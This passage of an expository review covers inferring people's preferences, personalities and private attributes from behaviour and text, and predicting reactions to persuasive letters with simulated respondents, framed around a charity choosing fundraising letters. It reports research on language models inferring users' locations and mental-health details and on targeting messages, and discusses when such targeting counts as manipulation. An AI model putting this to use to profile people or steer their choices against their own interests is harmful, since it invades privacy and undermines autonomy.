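Preferring simpler explanations does little to help the agent rule out the second and third descriptions, even though they seem silly. Solomonoff induction, from the previous section, favours simpler explanations by giving more weight to shorter programs. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any pair that fits the woman's behaviour must contain a full description of that behaviour, since running the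 planner on the reward reproduces it. Given a description of her behaviour, a few more lines of code are enough to produce any of the pairs in the table. For the first pair, those lines would reward whatever she does and then pick the action with the highest reward. All three pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.

A more realistic account might be that she wants wells that work, but sometimes gives money out of guilt and later regrets it. This account has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that doing so takes a lot of extra information. For example, anchoring is a bias in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect what they will pay for things. A full account would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.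 People also disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about which choices are rational.

Even if the realistic account turned out to be short, simplicity wouldn't reliably separate it from the version that reverses both the reward and the planner. The reversal takes only a few bits. Those bits do affect a program's weight, but which version is shorter depends on the details of the programming language, and "pick the highest" is no shorter than "pick the lowest". The proof does require a reasonable language, since one could invent a language in which the true account is a single symbol.

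### Ways around the theorem

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. The theorem applies to humans too, so they must share assumptions that don't come from watching behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and recommend building them into AI systems. For instance, an agent could assume that people are roughly rational but put too much weight on the near future. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer someone's preferences together with specific biases of this kind.

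More recent work also relies on extra assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who showed that the reward can be determined exactly if some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every situation. For the charity, this might be ignoring all letters. But the result also assumes a model of how people choose, which Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be inferred from behaviour.

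Some researchers hope to explain biases as the best use of a brain with limited time and energy. This would restrict the possible planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that the approach is extremely hard in practice and assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

What people say can also be evidence, but only if the agent assumes that they usually mean it. Speaking is an action too, so if the woman says she regrets a gift, the description of her as a creature of habit can include a habit of saying such things. Even if people mean what they say, their judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Brain scans might be more useful, because the theorem covers only behaviour, and a scan could show that she isn't simply following fixed habits. Researchers would still have to assume something about which brain activity amounts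 to wanting.

These replies seem good enough for many practical purposes. Hardly anyone believes that donors are anti-rational, so an agent can start by assuming they aren't. Inference is harder when sensible people disagree about whether something, such as giving out of guilt, is a mistake.

### How much a wrong model spoils the inference

Any assumption the agent makes about human error will be at least slightly wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did much more damage than the irrationality did. In one example, a person who can look only a few steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see the reward at the top. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the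 bottom reward must be nearly as good as the top one, or better.

Irrationality can help an observer who understands it. If someone always picks the best option, her choices reveal only the order of her preferences. But if she makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, the observer can also infer how close they are from how often she errs.

A short-sighted person is very different from a Boltzmann-rational one, but a model of a person can also be only slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first show that when actions can vary continuously, like the size of a gift, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

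The proof works by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the agent has seen. Suppose the woman gives $47.13, and the agent takes this as a sign of what she values. Someone with very different values might be especially fond of that exact amount. This quirk would hardly affect that person's overall pattern of giving, but it could make $47.13 the amount they were most likely to give. It would be a strange coincidence if a real person's quirks matched the data so neatly, and Hong and her co-authors think such cases are unlikely in practice.

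Their second result is more encouraging. Write θ* for the person's real reward weights and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Let D be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the person's real behaviour and the agent's model of it, averaged over the situations the person meets. Then under a certain condition,

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward, so cutting D to a quarter of its value halves the upper bound on the typical error. The constant c measures how clearly the person's actions distinguish one reward from another. If people with different goals behave almost alike, as they did with β = 0.1, c is small and the bound is weak.

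The condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person switch away from it. If you prefer chocolate to vanilla, a larger reward for chocolate shouldn't make you switch to vanilla. Most natural behaviour seems to meet this condition, but Hong and her co-authors found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

They checked the result in grids with simulated people who overestimated their control or were short-sighted, and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. In Lunar Lander, the agent had to infer the pad's position from how someone flew. They also collected games from ten real people, who tended to crash early because they didn't allow properly for gravity. An agent that assumed near-perfect flying misjudged the pad's position, but its estimate steadily improved as the researchers made its model match the real players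 more closely. The researchers found no sign that small errors in the model caused disastrous errors in the inferred reward.

This is good evidence that better human models help, but the test was easy. The agent had to infer a single number, and the "real" behaviour came from a program trained to imitate all ten players together. Hong and colleagues also assumed the data could single out one reward, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

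An agent may not notice when its model of how people choose is badly wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that if people don't choose the way the method assumes, it still produces a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the one they actually have.

### When prediction is enough

The charity's agent may not need to know what the woman wants. All three descriptions in the table give the same predictions, so an agent that only needs to predict whether she will give can use any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what she will do in every situation, so their theorem limits only what the agent can learn about her values, not how well it can predict her behaviour.

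In practice, the agent has seen her in very few situations and has to guess about the rest. Goals help because they carry over from one situation to another. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, used inferred goals to predict how someone will act in a new situation or under changed constraints. If someone builds a wall across the dot's usual path, the dot's destination is a good guide to where it will go, but a record of its past moves isn't enough.

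So the agent does have to choose between explanations after all when they fit the past equally well but lead to different predictions. Suppose two women have ignored every story letter. One cares about wells but believes that most of them break within a year, and the other doesn't care about wells. An evidence letter could persuade the first woman to give by changing her belief, while the second would ignore it. As with the two kinds of stranger on the mailing list, the agent can't tell them apart from what they have done so far.

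*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar problem in which people try to predict AI systems. An observer can only partly infer an AI's model of the world from its behaviour, so the observer may be unable to tell which of several actions the AI will take when the environment changes or someone intervenes. A letter that tries to change someone's beliefs is this kind of intervention.

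The woman's values also matter if the agent is supposed to avoid manipulating her. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent might be manipulating people when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. The guilt letter would count as manipulation if her gift is a serious mistake given what she wants, but not if the letter reminds her of something she values. She makes the same gift in either case, so an agent could predict her response perfectly without knowing whether it was manipulating her.

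## Using knowledge of other people to read one person

The charity's agent has one email and one click from the woman, but it may have data on thousands of other people. So far it has used that data only for prior probabilities, such as the 30 percent chance that a stranger responds to evidence. The data can also help it estimate a quantity it has measured only roughly, such as how analytical she is.

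### Shrinkage

Suppose people's levels of analytical thinking average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A short test measures the level, but with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. A woman scores 70. The best estimate of her true level is 60.

For example, a person can score 70 with a level of 60 and an error of +10, or with a level of 80 and an error of −10. The two errors are equally likely, but if levels follow a bell curve, people at 60 are about 55 times as common as people at 80. So most people who score 70 have scored above their level.

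When both levels and errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (her average score) + (1 − w) × (population average)

w = S² / (S² + E²/n)

Here S is the spread of true levels, E is the typical error of one test, and n is the number of tests she takes. With one test, w is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5, which gives an estimate of 60. If she takes four tests and averages 70, the errors partly cancel out, so w rises to 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls a noisy estimate towards the group average.

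An agent that took her single score at face value would typically be off by 10 points, as would one that ignored the test and guessed 50. Combining the score with the guess of 50 reduces the typical error to about 7 points, or about 4.5 points after four tests.

The agent can learn how much to shrink a score toward the average by testing many other people twice. If their first and second scores have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people, and w should be 0.5. If people hardly differed, with a spread of only 2, her score of 70 would move the estimate from 50 to 50.8.

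The estimate depends on which people the agent compares her with. If strangers who ask charities about old wells average 65, with the same spread, the best estimate after one test is 67.5. The formula also assumes that the errors in her four tests are independent. If she took them all on one unusually good afternoon, they may share the same error, and in the worst case the estimate stays at 60 however many tests she takes.

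### A network that learns what to expect of strangers

In this example, somebody had to decide what to measure and assume a bell curve. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network, ToMnet, that was trained to work out for itself what to expect of a stranger. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. ToMnet's subjects were all artificial agents, either simple programs or other neural networks, which moved around small grids with walls and coloured objects.

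ToMnet takes recordings of how an agent moved in a few past grids, along with a new grid. It predicts the agent's next move, which object the agent will take and where the agent will spend its time. Its input doesn't include the agent's rewards or program. One part of the network condenses the past recordings into a short list of numbers that describe the agent's character. A second part produces a similar list for the agent's current state of mind, and a third uses both lists to make the predictions.

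During training the network observes one agent after another, so memorising any one of them helps little. It has to get better at predicting what a new agent will do from a few observations. This process is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Rabinowitz and his co-authors compare what the network learns from all the agents to a prior, and the numbers it computes for one agent to a posterior.

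The simplest agents in "Machine Theory of Mind" had fixed probabilities of moving in each of four directions or staying put. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured a single action, while in another, most agents mixed their actions. If a new agent moves left once, Bayes' rule gives about a 96 percent chance that it will move left again in the first population, but only 25 percent in the second, up from 20 percent before the move. The paper's neural network, ToMnet, made nearly ideal predictions for agents from the population it had trained on and less accurate ones for agents from a different population. When trained on both, it learned to infer an agent's kind from its actions.

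In a later experiment, the agents were rewarded for reaching particular objects, and a fifth of them were also heavily penalized for each step. If an agent made a long detour to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object in the next grid. If the agent took the nearest object, the prediction was less certain, because the agent might have been avoiding the penalty for walking farther. Other agents could see only the squares around them. ToMnet learned to predict that these agents would act as if nothing had changed when objects swapped places out of their sight.

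Inverse planning would have needed an assumption about how these agents choose their actions. ToMnet could learn this from data because it only had to predict what they would do, not separate their goals from their mistakes. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* describes several successors, including ToMnet+, which infers a social network from interactions. But people vary much more than these agents do, and nobody has recorded thousands of people in comparable mazes. Also, nobody in the 2018 experiments sent the agents a message to change what they did.

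### What a language model knows about a stranger

Language models do a similar exercise on a much larger scale when they train on human writing. A model can better predict how a text continues if it picks up clues about the writer. Someone who opens an email by asking whether five-year-old wells still work is more likely to ask next about repairs than for a photograph. Training on many such texts can therefore give the model a broad prior about people. A new email then serves the same purpose as ToMnet's past recordings.

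The prior comes from people who write and from what they choose to write about, so it isn't a fair sample of humanity. A model may also state a guess from its prior as if it were a fact about the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a user and asked them to write personalised content. The models made multiple claims that the facts didn't support, and invented more when an attribute was harder to observe.

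Asking the models to check themselves didn't reliably show which ones did this most. Across 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to be the ones an external judge flagged most often. The correlation was −0.60, but with so few models the true figure could be close to zero. An agent that uses shrinkage would record the average as an uncertain guess about the woman, not as something she had revealed.

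### Guessing facts about a writer

Language models are good at working out certain facts about a writer from text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is from Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

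GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 percent), place of birth (92.7) and relationship status (91.5), and worst on education (67.8) and income (62.5). These figures aren't directly comparable, because always guessing the more common sex would be right at least half the time, while a random guess at a city would rarely be right. After a commercial tool had deleted the place names and other identifying details it detected, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent.

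The researchers produced the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles and recording what they could tell about each user. They tested the models only on answers they were at least "quite certain" of. The 85.5 percent therefore measures agreement with careful human readers on questions those readers could answer. It doesn't show how well GPT-4 would do on people whose comments gave the readers no evidence.

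Later work extended this to many more attributes. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) used a system called AutoProfiler to infer an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, with reported accuracies between 85 and 100 percent. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) examined conversations about mental health, some of them synthetic. The first guess was right for 76.5 percent of 2,166 inferred items, and at least one of three guesses was right for 94.3 percent.

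Allowing a model three guesses can make it look more perceptive than it is. In the mental-health conversations, the first guess at how often someone gets social or emotional support was right 39.6 percent of the time, but one of the three guesses was right 81.1 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the increase to the small number of possible answers. If there were five, three different random guesses would include the right one 60 percent of the time.

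### Reading personality from an interview

Personality is harder to infer than a home city, because people rarely state it and there is no record to check. Most studies use the Big Five traits, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). These studies usually treat people's own questionnaire answers as the truth.

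*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) uses interviews with 555 American adults about their daily lives and recent emotional experiences. Of these adults, 518 fully answered a ten-item questionnaire that measured five personality traits with two items each. Three language models, with no training on the task, estimated the questionnaire answers and the traits from the interview transcripts.

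The estimates correlated only weakly with the answers. The highest correlation for any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", which explains about 7 percent of the variance. The highest for a trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't make the trait estimates more accurate. When the models had only the first 100 words of an interview, which is closer to what the charity's agent has, most correlations fell below 0.06.

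Yet the estimates were very consistent. When one model scored 50 of the participants three times, agreement between the runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five traits, where 1 is perfect. This consistency doesn't show that the model measured the traits reliably, because the three runs used the same interview with each participant and the same habits of interpretation. Averaging more runs wouldn't remove an error they share.

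Different models can share errors too. The journal version, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports that different models' direct scores on the five traits had an agreement of 0.54 to 0.76 with each other, much better than their agreement with the participants' scores. One participant described a week full of recruitment events and time with friends. A model gave this person 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but the questionnaire score was 2. The model may have treated a busy week as evidence of a sociable character.

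The models also lacked a good estimate of the average participant. With full interviews, typical errors were 1.63 points for agreeableness and 1.59 for conscientiousness on a scale from 1 to 5. The participants' own scores had standard deviations of only 1.13 and 1.30. So an agent that knew the group's averages could have made smaller errors by ignoring the interviews and giving everyone the average score.

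### Learning from other people's scores

The natural remedy is to show a model how other people's interviews relate to their scores. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) did this with the same 518 people in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini (trained it further) on the interviews and scores of 80 percent of the participants, then tested it on the rest.

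For conscientiousness, the correlations in two training runs were 0.69 and 0.72. A newer model given only instructions reached 0.16. A much simpler method, which turned each interview into a list of numbers and fitted a linear formula to them, reached 0.57. The interviews therefore contained information about the participants' answers, but the models couldn't use it properly until they were trained on other people's interviews and scores.

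These results may overstate how well the method works. The interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had suffered injuries or trauma, first-year students and members of the public, and the questions differed between studies. If firefighters are more conscientious on average than students, part of a model's correlation could come from identifying who is a firefighter. That is a legitimate use of shrinkage, but it wouldn't help to tell one firefighter from another. The researchers also split participants into training and test groups only once, and the test group had only about 104 people.

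*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that training helps. More customised models agreed more with self-reports, and untrained large language models did worst. But untrained models have done better on other kinds of text. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) found moderate agreement when people spoke their thoughts freely or kept daily video diaries. Perhaps people reveal more about their usual selves this way than when an interviewer asks about a frightening fire.

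### Asking better questions

An agent that can talk to someone can ask questions instead of relying only on what the person has already written. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people held 20 short conversations with a language model, which asked questions such as what their ideal evening looked like. A separate model read all the transcripts and scored the five traits. The participants then filled in a standard 50-item questionnaire.

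The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Matšenas and his co-authors note that these are higher than the 0.29 to 0.33 that *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) obtained from Facebook posts, and suggest that follow-up questions help. But with 33 people, a measured correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers also didn't test whether the assessor would give the same person the same scores in a second interview, or from a second reading of the same transcripts.

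Participants rated the model's profiles and the questionnaire's profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. This suggests that people may accept such a test, but the same participants were again judging themselves, so their ratings don't independently confirm that the profiles are accurate.

### Traits that are easy and hard to read

The correlations with self-reports differ so much between these studies that no trait is simply easy to read.

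| Trait | Interviews, instructions only | Interviews, trained on other people (two runs) | Guided conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69, 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.39, 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.09, −0.14 | 0.46 |

The first two columns come from Zhu and colleagues and the last from Matšenas and colleagues. After training, conscientiousness and agreeableness were the easiest traits to read from the interviews but the hardest to read from the guided conversations. The questions may explain part of this difference. Someone describing how they cope with a stressful job has little reason to mention art or foreign travel, while the guided conversations asked directly where people would like to go and why.

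The quality of the questionnaire matters too. In the interview study, participants' answers to the two openness items were poorly correlated with each other, and their openness scores varied less than their scores on any other trait, so even someone who judged openness perfectly would have matched those scores badly.

Another kind of mistake, rating everyone too high or too low on a trait, is easier to fix. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) compared two models' readings of 1,214 Italian Facebook users with the users' own answers. The models underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness and overestimated extraversion. If a model rates everybody half a point too extraverted, an agent with enough data on other people can subtract the half point, but that won't correct a reading that puts people in the wrong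 order.

This suggests that the woman's email gives the charity's agent decent evidence of facts she mentions or hints at, but poor evidence of her personality. A model's stated confidence may not reflect this limit. In research that 360info describes, a language model often gave high-confidence personality estimates from too little text.

### From a personality score to a reaction

A model that matched the woman's questionnaire perfectly would predict how she describes herself, which is not quite the same as what she is like. A woman who sees herself as a careful giver may say so in an interview and again on a form, and still give to whoever rings the doorbell. Matšenas and his co-authors acknowledge that validating one self-description against another is "inherently circular".

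Even if an agent infers a person's traits accurately, those traits may not predict what the person does in a particular situation. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) measured participants' traits and then examined how they used a conversational assistant. Neither extraversion nor conscientiousness reliably predicted how much people wrote, how many questions they asked or how long they stayed.

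The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the personality ratings models made from people's spoken thoughts and diaries also predicted their emotions, stress levels and social behaviour. This is better evidence than a match with a questionnaire, because it connects the ratings to people's lives. But the agent has to predict the difference a letter makes, and this evidence only covers what people are like without one.

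Knowing a trait, like knowing who the loyal donors are, can help the agent predict who will give without helping it choose a letter. The trait helps with that choice only if high and low scorers respond differently to the two letters.

To find out whether a trait changes the advantage of one letter over the other, the charity could infer the trait for many strangers, send each of them one of the letters at random, and compare the results. If half the recipients score high on the trait and about a fifth of all recipients give, the charity needs about 6,400 letters to measure how much the advantage differs between high and low scorers, with a typical error of 2 percentage points.

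Shrinkage also applies to this result. Suppose that in earlier trials with other traits, the true differences averaged zero and had a spread of 1 point. The new trial finds that the evidence letter's advantage is 5 points larger among analytical people. The weight on this finding is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the best estimate of the difference is only 1 point. That estimate also assumes that the charity can identify analytical people as well as it did in the trial, but it has only one email to judge this woman by.

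## Predicting reactions by simulating people with language models

The charity could learn how strangers respond to its letters by mailing thousands of them, but that costs money and takes months. It could instead ask people who persuade for a living to predict the responses. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested how well such people predict the effects of political messages.

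Researchers collected 172 messages on 21 issues, including legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. To measure the messages' effects, they randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three of the issues or none at all, then asked for their opinions. They also asked 1,524 professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 21,247 members of the public, to predict how well the messages would work. Both groups did barely better than chance. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91 percent of the professionals had worked directly on messaging, but neither experience nor expertise in an issue improved their predictions.

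The task was hard partly because practitioners had already used all of these messages, so there were probably few obviously bad ones. Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes to masks. The predictions correlated with the real effects, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. But all three groups overestimated the size of the effects.

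A language model therefore doesn't have to predict reactions very well to be useful to a fundraiser.

### A simulated mailing

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a given person or kind of person would. To test the story letter, the agent writes a short description of a possible donor, adds the letter, and asks the model whether this person would give. It repeats this with many descriptions that match the people on its mailing list and averages the answers. Then it does the same without a letter and subtracts:

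estimated effect of m = (1/K) Σ [r̂ₖ(m) − r̂ₖ(no letter)]

Here K is the number of simulated people and r̂ₖ(m) is the simulated answer of person k to message m. If 24 percent of the simulated people give after the story letter, 27 percent after the evidence letter and 21 percent without a letter, the estimated effects are 3 percentage points for the story letter and 6 for the evidence letter.

The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same simulated person may give in one run and refuse in the next. With 1,000 answers per letter, this randomness alone causes a typical error of about 1.9 points in the difference between the letters. With 100,000 answers, the error falls to about 0.2 points. The extra answers measure the model's prediction more precisely, but that prediction may still be wrong about real people.

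Unlike a real mailing, a simulation can show both letters to the same woman, in separate conversations so that neither affects the other.

The agent could also skip the simulated people and ask the model directly how much each letter would raise donations. The Living Library's *Automated Social Science* describes a system that used language models to simulate social situations, including an auction. When asked directly for the results, the model was good at predicting whether an effect would be positive or negative, but not how large it would be. Its direct guesses at auction prices were inaccurate, even though the simulated auctions closely matched economic theory. However, the results it was asked to predict came from simulations, so this doesn't show which method is better at predicting real people.

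Language models can be very good at directly forecasting the results of a real experiment. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared model and human forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

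### Predicting the results of experiments

One experiment might happen to suit the model, but Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer used simulated respondents to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The latest version of their paper, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in Nature in July 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers who ran the experiments had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

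The researchers gave GPT-4 each experiment's materials and answer scales, along with profiles of imaginary participants. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that the profiles listed age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

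Such a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the model can pick the better of two messages. Suppose that two messages in one experiment have effects of 10 and 12 points, and two in another have effects of 1 and 3. A forecaster who predicts 12 and 10 for the first pair and 3 and 1 for the second picks the worse message both times. The predictions still have a correlation of 0.91 with the true effects, because they correctly identify which experiment has the larger effects.

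Megastudies are closer to the charity's problem of choosing a letter, because they test many interventions on the same outcome. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects, which were harder to predict for both the model and the experts. GPT-4's correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A charity usually can't check a simulation against known effects, because it wants to predict responses to letters it hasn't sent. It may instead check whether the simulated donors behave like its real donors. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, argue that this check provides very little evidence about a letter's effect.

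Their argument follows from the subtraction. If the simulation is wrong by some amount with the letter and by some amount without it, then

error in the effect = error with the letter − error without the letter

Equal errors cancel even when they are large, so the damage comes from errors that differ, even small ones. An example would be two simulations of the strangers moved by stories from the charity's mailing list.

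| | No letter | Story letter | Evidence letter | Average error | Story letter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real strangers | 20% | 26% | 18% | | 8 points |
| Accurate-looking simulation | 20% | 21% | 22% | 3 points | −1 point |
| Over-generous simulation | 35% | 41% | 33% | 15 points | 8 points |

The charity would choose the wrong letter if it relied on the accurate-looking simulation, even though that simulation is much more realistic and perfectly matches the people who got no letter, who are often the only people the charity has records on. The other simulation greatly overestimates everyone's willingness to give but would still lead the charity to the right choice.

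To test whether this happens in practice, Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The experiment measured people's belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and their actions in a task where they could plant up to eight trees. Li and Ji had three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulate every participant from a profile that included age, education, possessions and politics.

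The language models' simulated answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two standard statistical formulas, fitted to real participants' answers, did slightly better, with errors of 23 to 24 points. The gap was larger for the effects, where the language models were off by about 9 points and the formulas by about 4. Fitting the formulas to real answers gave them an advantage, but the comparison still shows that methods with similar errors in the answers can have very different errors in the effects.

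Li and Ji then tested several prompts on participants who had seen no message, as the charity might do with its records. A prompt that included the real answers of six similar people produced the most realistic answers. But when they used this prompt to estimate effects, the errors grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error for tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt told the model to work out a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting an answer. It didn't consistently make the answers more realistic, but it reduced the errors in the effects in eight of the nine combinations.

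Countries where the simulated answers were more realistic didn't reliably have more accurate predicted effects either. The correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 people in 27.

Some of this weak relationship may be due to chance. The main experiment had only about 80 people per condition in each country. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a measured effect would typically be off by about 4 points, so even a perfect simulation would seem to make errors. But chance doesn't explain why the models did so much worse than the formulas, since both were tested against the same noisy measurements.

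These results are compatible with GPT-4's success on the 70 experiments, since a model that doubled every effect would have large errors but a perfect correlation. Hewitt and his co-authors compared predicted effects with real effects, which is the kind of check Li and Ji call for. Li and Ji suggest using simulations to screen candidate messages before testing them on people. The results are a reason not to trust simulated effects when the only check is that the simulated people look realistic.

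### From being convinced to giving

Li and Ji's models made their largest errors on tree planting. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with the number of trees they planted. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the prompt about values and obligations. The models seem to have overestimated how much believing in climate change leads people to act.

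A simulated woman who finds the evidence letter convincing may therefore donate, while the real woman puts the letter on the kitchen table and forgets about it. All 70 experiments in the main GPT-4 test were surveys, and survey answers are usually closer to attitudes than to actions such as donating.

Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to remove or reverse their arguments. Predicted beliefs and policy support generally moved in the direction of the argument, but predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes was evidently not enough to correct how it linked the two. The instruction reduced the error in predicted actions by 2 points for one message, made almost no difference for another, and increased the error by 8 points for a third.

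### Training on past experiments

A more thorough remedy is to train the model on what people did. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and fine-tuned language models on them. On studies entirely absent from training, their best model's predictions were 36 percent better aligned with the distribution of human answers. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new studies. But by Li and Ji's argument, matching the distribution of answers tests realism and doesn't establish that the predicted effects are right.

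In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues made the larger claim that their language model Centaur could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that someone can describe in natural language. They had fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments. They tested it on people and whole experiments that they had left out of training, and also checked whether its internal activity could predict brain scans.

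Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, accepts that testing on held-out experiments is good practice, but thinks Centaur's success shows only that it predicts accurately on the kinds of task it was trained on. This seems right for the charity's purposes. About 44 percent of the experiments in Psych-101 are reward-maximising tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, which are very different from reacting to a letter about a well.

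### Simulating one person

The agent wants to predict how one particular woman will react. If it had much more than an email from her, it could build a "digital twin", a simulated respondent based on a person's interviews or earlier survey answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built such simulations from long interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a major American survey 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

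The 85 percent score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it isn't the share of answers the twin got right. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a twin that matches 68 percent of their original answers scores 85 percent. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins didn't replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

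Predicting someone's reaction to a new message is a more direct test. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a September 2026 study in which 1,511 Serbian adults reported how they would react to 56 social media posts. Twenty-seven language models tried to predict whether each person would like, dislike, share or comment on a post, or do nothing. The models were right 70.7 percent of the time on average. But because some reactions, such as sharing, were rare, always guessing the most common answers would have been right about 79.3 percent of the time.

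The researchers then asked the better models only whether people would like or dislike each post. The score was the average of the accuracy for likes and the accuracy for dislikes, so guessing "like" every time would score 50 percent. The best models scored about 65.5 percent, which means they predicted individual reactions only modestly better than chance. Giving them more detailed profiles hardly helped.

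### Adding a model of how beliefs change

A prompt can describe a cautious accountant from Ohio without specifying how much a piece of evidence should change the accountant's mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, supply that part as an equation. One of their equations, Grether's α–β model, extends Bayes' rule:

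new odds = (strength of the evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

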